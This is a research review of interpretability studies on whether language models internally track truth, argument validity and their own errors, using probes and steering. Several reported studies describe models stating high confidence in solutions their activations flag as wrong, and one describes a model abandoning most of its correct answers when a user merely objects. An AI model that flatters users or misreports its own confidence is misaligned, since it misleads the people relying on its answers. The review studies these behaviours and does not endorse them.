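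The overlap can explain only part of the bias. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, Bertolazzi and colleagues found that the content effect was about 0.06 higher when similarity was 0.1 higher, and 0.19 higher when models answered directly instead of reasoning first. The overlap helps predict how biased a model will be, but a model that has it can still avoid most of the bias by writing out its reasoning.

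### Correcting the verdicts

Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to separate the two tasks by steering. They averaged the activations for all the arguments and subtracted the average for all the single statements:

correction = average in the validity task − average in the truth task

Adding 1.5 times this vector at one layer reduced Qwen2.5-32B's content effect for direct answers from 0.348 to 0.072. The vector represents only the difference between the two tasks, not which arguments are valid, so this result suggests that part of the bias comes from treating a question about validity as a question about truth.

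The correction did not make the model much better at logic, though. Overall accuracy rose only from 81.6 to 82.2 percent. Since the content effect is the gap between arguments where logic and belief agree and those where they conflict, the two accuracies follow from the published figures:

accuracy where they agree = overall accuracy + half the content effect

accuracy where they conflict = overall accuracy − half the content effect

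| Condition | Logic and belief agree | Logic and belief conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 99% | 64% |
| Direct answer with correction | 86% | 79% |
| Written reasoning | 99% | 90% |

The correction improved performance on the hard arguments but reduced it nearly as much on the easy ones. Written reasoning also improved performance on the hard arguments, without reducing it on the easy ones.

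Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) found a similar trade-off in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*. They generated about 16,000 syllogisms and computed a direction pointing from activations that led to wrong verdicts towards those that led to correct ones. In Llama 3.2 3B, steering one way along this direction improved accuracy on valid arguments, and steering the other way improved it on invalid ones. This would happen if the direction mainly changed how likely the model was to answer "valid", whereas a direction for better reasoning should improve accuracy on both kinds of argument.

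They therefore chose the steering direction separately for each argument. A simple classifier found the training arguments with the most similar activations, and the direction depended on whether most of them were valid. Accuracy rose from 78 to 93 percent, and the content effect, by their own measure, fell from 17.5 to 4 points. The activations evidently separated valid from invalid arguments better than the model's answers did, much as the probe of Burns and colleagues had outperformed the models' own answers. However, the training and test arguments used the same logical patterns, so the classifier may have matched familiar patterns and might fail on new ones.

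Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that models confuse validity with truth because most valid arguments in ordinary text also have true premises. This fits the predictive view, since separating validity from truth would rarely improve a prediction. *Position* (2025), a critique of reasoning tests for models that have only been pre-trained, goes further and argues that such models are indifferent to validity. In one example, a model given "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Sam made dinner. Therefore," concludes that Ann had lunch. This doesn't follow, because Sam might have made dinner anyway, but the model produces it with the same internal circuits that it uses for valid conclusions. The argument may hold for those models, but it doesn't fit the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, which called valid arguments valid far more often than it did invalid ones, whether their conclusions were true or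 false.

### Soundness

Part of the content effect could come from models judging whether an argument is sound, which requires true premises as well as valid reasoning. A valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise, so a person who took "valid" to mean "good" would reject it. One of the alternative prompts that Bertolazzi and colleagues used told the models to judge an argument's "logical soundness" and then answer "valid" or "invalid". But judging soundness can't explain why Qwen accepted a third of the invalid arguments with true conclusions, since an invalid argument is unsound even if its premises are true.

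A search found no experiments on soundness that varied both the form of an argument and the truth of its premises. The closest match is the dataset built by Valentino and colleagues, in which the truth of the premises varies along with that of the conclusion. They probed for validity and plausibility, but not for the combination that makes an argument sound.

An experiment could keep the conclusion the same throughout, for example "All labradors are canines", which is true:

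| Premises | Valid | Premises true | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labradors are dogs; all dogs are canines | yes | yes | yes |
| All labradors are cats; all cats are canines | yes | no | no |
| All labradors are mammals; all canines are mammals | no | yes | no |
| All labradors are birds; all canines are birds | no | no | no |

Training a probe to pick out the first row would not be enough. Suppose the model encodes validity and the truth of the premises separately, and the probe gives one point for each. The rows then score 2, 1, 1 and 0, and a cut-off of 1.5 selects the sound argument, although only the probe has combined the two properties. A sign that the model had combined them would be a positive value of

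interaction = (row 1 − row 2) − (row 3 − row 4)

For the scores above, the interaction is (2 − 1) − (1 − 0) = 0. A signal that was 1 for sound arguments and 0 for all others would have an interaction of 1.

In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, a behavioural test of whether models check premises, Madiraju (2026) added invented premises to mathematics word problems. When a question began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio" and asked for a total in dollars, the model replied that the problem contained no financial information. When the question began "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the model calculated a total of $42, although the problem gave no price. Across four models, the share of replies pointing out that the question couldn't be answered was 8 to 30 percentage points lower when the invented premise could be used in the calculation.

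Madiraju acknowledges that it can be reasonable to accept a premise for the sake of the question, and judging validity requires doing so. Another experiment found a failure that is harder to excuse. It altered a figure partway through a worked solution so that the figure contradicted the problem. Gemma-4-E2B, the one model tested, pointed out the error only 34 percent of the time. When the altered figure came in the middle of the solution, the model reached the correct answer in 23 percent of cases, compared with 78 percent when the figure was missing.

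### Signs of a correct answer in the model's own reasoning

When reasoning models work on a problem, they often reach an answer, question it and try another approach. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split the models' reasoning wherever words like "wait" or "double-check" marked a new attempt. They labelled the answer at the end of each attempt as correct or incorrect and trained a probe to predict this label from the model's activation at that point. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the probe's AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.84 on three sets of mathematics problems, but only 0.67 on logic puzzles. Probes trained on mathematics scored even lower on the puzzles, from 0.56 to 0.63.

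Some of the signal appeared before the answer. A probe predicting whether the coming answer would be correct was 79 percent accurate at its best and about 14 points less accurate a tenth of the way through the attempt. These accuracies are weak evidence by themselves, because about 77 percent of the answers were correct. The AUROC of 0.84 at the end of an attempt on the same problems is better evidence.

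The models also kept reasoning after reaching a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues stopped the Llama model as soon as the probe's estimated probability that an answer was correct exceeded 0.85. This reduced token use by about 24 percent and lowered accuracy only from 88.6 to 88.2 percent. The model apparently did not make full use of the information in its activations, at least in deciding when to stop.

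But the labels only record whether the answer was right, and a model can reach a right answer through a bad argument, just as an invalid syllogism can have a true conclusion. These probes may therefore be better at detecting believable conclusions than good arguments.

### Errors that activations reveal but steering doesn't repair

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, May 2026) compared a model's stated confidence in its answers with a probe of its activations. Qwen2.5-3B solved mathematics problems step by step and then rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.87 for correct solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones. These ratings separated correct from wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.67, while a linear probe on the activation at the end of the solution reached 0.95. In one wrong solution, the model calculated how much milk a farmer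 collects in a week by multiplying the daily amount by 30 instead of 7. It rated its confidence 5, but the probe gave a 0.93 probability that the solution was wrong.

Even after the first step alone, the probe scored 0.79, while a classifier using the words of that step scored 0.59. Yuan and colleagues infer that models detect their errors internally but express confidence in them.

They then tried to use the signal to improve the answers, with little success:

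- Removing the error direction from the activations raised accuracy by at most 4 points, and doing so strongly lowered it by 6 points in the 3-billion-parameter model.
- Asking the model to revise every solution lowered accuracy by 3 points. Asking it to revise only the solutions that were actually wrong raised accuracy by 1 point.
- Blending in activations from a correct solution made the output incoherent, and in one version accuracy fell to zero.
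- When the model wrote 12 solutions to each problem, choosing the one with the lowest error score gave 62 percent accuracy. Choosing at random gave 56 percent, and taking the most common answer gave 75 percent.

Yuan and colleagues compare the signal to a thermometer, which can measure a fever but can't cure it. The failure to choose among the 12 solutions suggests a simpler explanation, that the probe mostly detects how hard a problem is. A probe that detected only difficulty would separate correct from wrong solutions well across a mixed set of problems, because most failures occur on hard ones, but it couldn't help choose among solutions to the same problem. The probe does detect more than difficulty, since on 18 problems that Qwen2.5-3B solved only sometimes, wrong solutions had an average error score of 0.48 and correct ones 0.28. But most of the 0.95 may come from differences between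 problems.

The probe's AUROC at the end of the solution was 0.80 rather than 0.95 on a sample of 89 problems, and 0.74 on the 7-billion-parameter model. The experiment limited solution length, in some cases to 512 tokens. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model solved only 33 percent of the training problems, compared with 62 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model, so the limit may have cut off many of the larger model's solutions before they reached an answer. A probe could easily detect an unfinished solution without judging its reasoning.

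Transplanting activations also provides weak evidence. An activation from one solution carries information about that solution's wording and position in the text, so inserting it into another could disrupt the output for reasons unrelated to errors.

### A wrong step and a failing attempt

A probe that predicts failure after the first step may be detecting that the problem is hard or that the chosen approach is unpromising. It can't be detecting a mistake that the model makes in the third step. Whether an attempt will end in a correct answer often differs from whether a given step follows from what came before. A model can make an algebra mistake and correct it later, or take a valid step in an approach that won't lead to the answer.

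Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, took wrong solutions by Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and had the model continue from many points along each solution, usually 8 or 16 times per point. The success rate at a point is the share of continuations that reached the correct answer. They defined the failing step as the first after which the success rate never again exceeds 0.1.

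Suppose 8 continuations from each of six steps give success rates of 5/8, 4/8, 0/8, 2/8, 0/8 and 0/8. The failing step is the fifth rather than the third, because two continuations from the fourth step still succeed. This definition doesn't require the fifth step to contain an error.

Probes trained to predict whether the final answer was correct reached an AUROC of 0.81. A classifier that used only features of the text, such as how often the model checked or reversed its work, reached 0.77 to 0.78. The probes' lead fell just short of the 0.05 that Subhnil and colleagues had set in advance as the minimum for concluding that a probe used information in the activations. In the larger model, the probe also predicted at least a 50 percent chance of success for 81 percent of the solutions that a single step had made unrecoverable.

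To locate that step, they trained another probe directly on examples of failing steps. Their baseline ignored the text and the activations and always picked a step a fixed fraction of the way through the solution, which works fairly well because failing steps tend to come late. In the smaller model, the baseline came within two steps of the correct step 46.9 percent of the time and the probe 46.3 percent. The probe didn't beat the baseline in any of ten runs. Averaging the predictions of five probes did slightly better than the baseline under one training setup but not clearly under another.

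This negative result may partly reflect noisy labels, since 8 or 16 continuations give only a rough estimate of a success rate. For about half of the solutions, the researchers also took the final step's activation from a position in an earlier step. They weren't testing whether a model internally represents a step as invalid, but they cite two studies that did detect invalid steps, one from the geometry of activations and the other from maps of the model's internal computation. An experiment to distinguish a judgment of the step from a forecast of failure would need to include mistakes that the model later corrects and valid steps that don't lead to a correct answer. A signal for bad reasoning should respond to the mistakes even when the final answer is right.

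## Whether the assessment happens unasked and governs what the model says

In most of the experiments on arguments, the model had to judge whether an argument was valid or solve a problem. A model might assess claims only when asked to. If it also does so while merely processing a text, that supports the view that models assess what they read. Whether the assessment affects what the model writes next is a separate question, since a model could detect a falsehood without changing what it writes.

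### Statements nobody asked about

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, gave small Llama and Gemma chat models the same statements in two forms. One prompt contained only the statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France." The other had the question "Is the following correct?" before the statement and the cue "Answer:" after it. They fitted a truth probe at every layer, at the last token of each prompt.

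For simple facts, the probes separated true from false statements almost perfectly even when the model was not asked anything. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, they already did so at layer 4 for plain statements about cities. But the early probes were probably detecting something other than truth, because between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on plain statements got the negated versions almost entirely backwards. Probes handled both only from the middle layers on. Bürger and colleagues had explained such reversals with two directions, one general and one that flips when a statement is negated. At layer 7, the flipping direction accounted for about 38 percent of the variation related to truth and the general one for about 10 percent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues studied, the two were equal, and after that the general direction accounted for more. Their two directions therefore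 seem to describe a stage in how the model processes a sentence.

The unasked assessment includes some arithmetic. True statements such as "37 + 15 = 52" also separated from false ones, though only in later layers. A probe trained on these sums also distinguished true from false statements about cities, with an average AUROC of 0.96.

Putting the question to the model turned the truth directions for simple facts almost at right angles to those for bare statements. The control experiments suggest that this shift came from the cue "Answer:" rather than from the model assessing a claim differently when asked about it. When Poulis and colleagues kept the question and dropped the cue, the directions stayed close to those for bare statements. Putting a nonsense sentence before the statement and the cue after it also turned the directions, though less than a real question did. The large shift therefore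 occurs when the model has to start an answer, which fits the earlier evidence that the end of a statement and the start of the answer are separate sites. The experiment did not intervene on the signal at either site, so it doesn't show whether the one at the end of the statement feeds the one at the answer.

The signal weakened when the model had to keep track of intermediate results. The probes were again nearly perfect on statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", which require only two look-ups. With three cities, which requires counting, the AUROC fell to about 0.8, and with five it was 0.82. A probe trained on two-city lists scored only 0.57 on five-city lists. In arithmetic, true and false equations became hard to tell apart once they contained two or three operations.

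Asking did not help with the hardest equations. Even with the question included, a probe trained and tested on equations with three operations scored 0.59. The harder statements were also longer, and Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could answer these questions, so some of the decline may have occurred because the models did not know the answers. Still, a model that isn't asked seems only to recall facts and do short sums in a single pass.

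### How people read

Psychologists have argued over the same question about people. Daniel Gilbert holds that people at first believe any message they understand. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* summarizes his view as saying that rejecting a false message comes later and takes time and attention. The opposing view, which *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims* traces to Descartes, is that people can hold a claim in mind without judging it and decide afterwards whether it is true or false.

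*More than true or false* describes an experiment in which Tobias Richter and colleagues tested whether readers check claims when they have no reason to. People read simple statements one word at a time and had to say whether the last word was spelled correctly. They took longer to answer "yes" when the statement was false, so a reader would be slower to confirm the spelling of "Canada" in "Paris is in Canada". The task did not require them to judge truth, but they evidently did so anyway, and this interfered with answering "yes". The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that rejecting a claim always takes deliberate effort.

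Richter and Maier later distinguished two steps. According to *Validation of illustrated texts*, readers first monitor a text quickly and passively, and may then work deliberately on anything that doesn't fit. How much readers slow down at an inconsistency is only weakly related to whether they can point it out afterwards, so people too can register a problem without ever mentioning it.

The spelling experiment would be easy to repeat with a model. Researchers could ask whether the last word of a statement is spelled correctly and measure whether "yes" becomes less probable when the statement is false. A drop would show that the model uses a truth signal in a task that doesn't require one. Ravfogel and colleagues found that false sentences made Llama-3-8B less sure of the next fact, which is already some evidence of this kind.

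### How much the activations add to the output

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) traces where a model loses information that a probe can detect but its answers don't reflect. The researchers gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 sets of premises, each with a proposed conclusion. Half of the conclusions followed, and the other half contained one change that made them wrong. Asked to reply YES or NO, the model replied YES every time, so its accuracy was 50 percent. A probe tested on argument structures outside its training set reached an AUROC of 0.96.

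The model's output contained most of this information too. The reply depends on the difference between the scores that the model gives to the two possible tokens:

margin = score for YES − score for NO

The model answers YES whenever the margin is above zero. Suppose two valid arguments have margins of 6 and 4, and two invalid ones have margins of 3 and 2. The model answers YES to all four, but a cut-off of 3.5 would separate the valid from the invalid. The real margins had an AUROC of 0.89. A single cut-off fitted on other argument structures raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had about the same effect, mostly by shifting the margins so that zero fell in the middle. When the model reasoned in writing first, its accuracy reached 90 percent.

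In the versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the margin reached 0.98 and the probe 0.99, so the activations provided almost no information beyond the output. Still, on the 82 arguments that the 4-billion-parameter model judged wrongly, the probe was right 63 percent of the time.

In the smallest model, the probe partly detected plausibility. It still scored 0.82 without the premises, because many of the altered conclusions sounded odd. But for conclusions that only swapped who did what to whom, it scored 0.59 without the premises and 0.92 with them, so the model had compared the conclusion with the premises.

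In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) seemed to find a far larger gap. They averaged the difference between the activations for correct and incorrect answers to 50 questions, then used the resulting direction to choose answers to new questions. For comparison, they chose the answer whose tokens the model gave the highest average log-probability. Using the direction instead raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a set of science questions from 48 to 80 percent. On TruthfulQA, the set of questions that invite misconceptions, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 29 to 80 percent.

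The comparison is unfair to the baseline, which uses no labelled questions, while the direction uses 50. The baseline also never presents the options to the model together. On TruthfulQA, the direction may also reflect how right answers to trick questions tend to sound. In the three smallest models, a direction learned from the science questions gained only 5 to 13 points on TruthfulQA, compared with 38 to 45 for one learned from TruthfulQA itself.

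The advantage also disappeared when the model generated the answers itself. On trivia questions, using the direction to pick the best of five generated answers gave 35.3 percent accuracy, while taking the model's most likely answer gave 36.0 percent. A perfect choice among the five would have given 46.7 percent. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this failure to format, because they had computed the direction from short answers, while the generated ones varied in length and wording. They think their results as a whole suggest that the activations contain more information about correctness than the model uses in its output.

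### Confidence and commitment

If a model has a position on its own answer, this should show in what it does with the answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested eight models in two stages. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". Nothing in the first stage mentioned that decision. Kumaran then compared how well the rating predicted two things:

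gap = AUROC for the later decision − AUROC for correctness

Over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, the ratings scored an average of 0.16 higher for the decision than for correctness. A rating with that gap could score 0.76 for the decision and 0.60 for correctness. For the probability that the models gave to their chosen option, the average gap was close to zero.

If a model withholds every answer it rates below 70, its ratings will predict its decisions perfectly, even if they are only rough estimates of correctness. So a gap between how well ratings predict decisions and how well they predict correctness proves little by itself. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that the answer's probability could explain. In the four models that answered without written reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but no longer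 predicted correctness (0.49). Kumaran infers that a rating partly reflects the model's readiness to stand by the answer, separate from the evidence for it.

A simpler explanation is that a model may form one estimate of whether it is right, and both the rating and the decision follow that estimate, including its errors. The errors would then predict the decision but not whether the answer is correct, just as people who are mistakenly sure of an answer tend to stand by it. Random errors would not explain why the remainder was higher for wrong answers than for right ones in several combinations. But the result doesn't rule out that a rating reflects the model's actual estimate, which is often mistaken.

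The activations provide stronger evidence that the model takes a position on its answer. In Gemma 4 31B, Kumaran probed the token right after the answer, before the model had received any prompt about withholding it. A probe for the model's later decision on whether to withhold the answer reached an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached 0.66. The decision probe reached only 0.68 at the end of the question, so most of the signal arose once the model had answered.

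Kumaran also steered Gemma 4 along a direction for high and low confidence ratings, after removing the part it shared with the answer's probability. Steering towards low confidence made the model withhold more answers, while steering towards high confidence had less effect, perhaps because the model withheld only about 15 percent without steering. The state is loosely related to whether the answer is correct, since all eight models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, by 3 to 26 percentage points.

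### After the user speaks again

A model's position should also stay the same when a user merely repeats the question. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B 200 trivia questions, and it answered 119 correctly and 81 incorrectly. Tran then varied only the user's next message.

| The user's next message | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
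| Agrees with the answer | 2 | 8 |
| Objects without giving another answer | 12 | 71 |
| States the correct answer | 57 | 10 |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
| Objects and gives the correct answer | 65 | 15 |
| Objects and gives a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

When the user objected without giving an answer or a reason, the model abandoned more than half of its right answers. When the user only stated an answer, its truth made little difference. The model switched to a correct answer in 70 percent of the cases where it had been wrong, and to a wrong answer in 65 percent of the cases where it had been right. When the user also objected, those rates were 80 percent and 25 percent. It is odd that adding an objection made a wrong answer less persuasive, and Tran doesn't explain it. None of these messages offers an argument, so the table shows how easily the model changes its answer but not how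 it responds to reasons.

Tran fitted a probe for correctness on the model's first answers and left it unchanged for the rest of the conversation. When the user asked again and the model repeated a wrong answer, the probe's estimate that the answer was correct rose by 0.38 on average. The estimate also rose when the model switched to the correct answer, and it fell when the model gave up a right one. The probe thus followed whatever answer the model settled on. On questions not used to fit the probe, the rise after a repeated error was still 0.32. Of the six models tested, only Qwen2.5-7B and, less strongly, Llama 3 8B showed this rise consistently. Tran did not steer the model, so the probe may be reading a by-product of repeating an answer rather than something that helps cause the repetition.

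After users objected and offered wrong answers, the activation probe's AUROC for correctness fell from 0.85 to 0.65. But when Tran asked the model whether its own answer was true, the probability it gave to "true" separated right answers from wrong ones as well as before, with an AUROC of about 0.86. A frozen probe can evidently stop detecting information that the model still has and can express.

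The model also made some use of that information when it was allowed to abstain. It withheld 94 percent of the wrong answers it had just repeated, but also 62 percent of the right ones. Without that option, it kept giving wrong answers that it often had grounds to doubt. Asking again until the fifth turn corrected only two of the 81 errors, and starting a new chat corrected none.

### Holding a position and carrying information

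Gemma 4's state after answering is the best candidate for a position that a model holds and acts on. It was there before anyone asked for a decision, it predicted the decision very well, and shifting a related direction changed what the model did. But it might only be general caution. Steering towards low confidence could make a model say "I don't know" about everything, including claims it has good reason to accept. A position on a particular claim should also change when the model learns something relevant to that claim, and Kumaran didn't test this.

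Qwen3-0.6B is the clearest case of a model carrying information without acting on it. Its margins ranked valid arguments above invalid ones, but it always replied YES, and a researcher had to choose a cut-off before the ranking could be used to classify them. Other cases are the impossible statistics that models spotted in isolation but gave weight to in a workplace chat, and the error signals that could not be used to repair a solution. The general truth direction is another, to the extent that steering along it failed to improve answers. Whether models act on the signals found in bare statements is unknown, because Poulis and colleagues didn't look at what the models wrote.

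Qwen2.5-7B's doubts about its own errors are an intermediate case, since they affected its behaviour only when someone offered it a way to express them. People have many views of this kind. *The persuasiveness puzzle about bootstrapping* gives the example of someone in London who has never considered whether there are more than 13 bicycles in Shenzhen, but will take a position when the question comes up. A judgment formed on request can therefore still be real. However, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned most of its right answers in response to a bare objection.

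Researchers could test whether Gemma 4 holds a position by measuring how it responds to reasons after it has answered. If it holds one, its internal state after the answer should shift when a user gives it a good reason for doubt and return when the user withdraws that reason, and its decision to give or withhold the answer should change accordingly. Steering the state back while the reason still stands should restore the original decision. If the decision changes with the reason but not with the steering, the probe has found information about the position somewhere other than where the decision is made.
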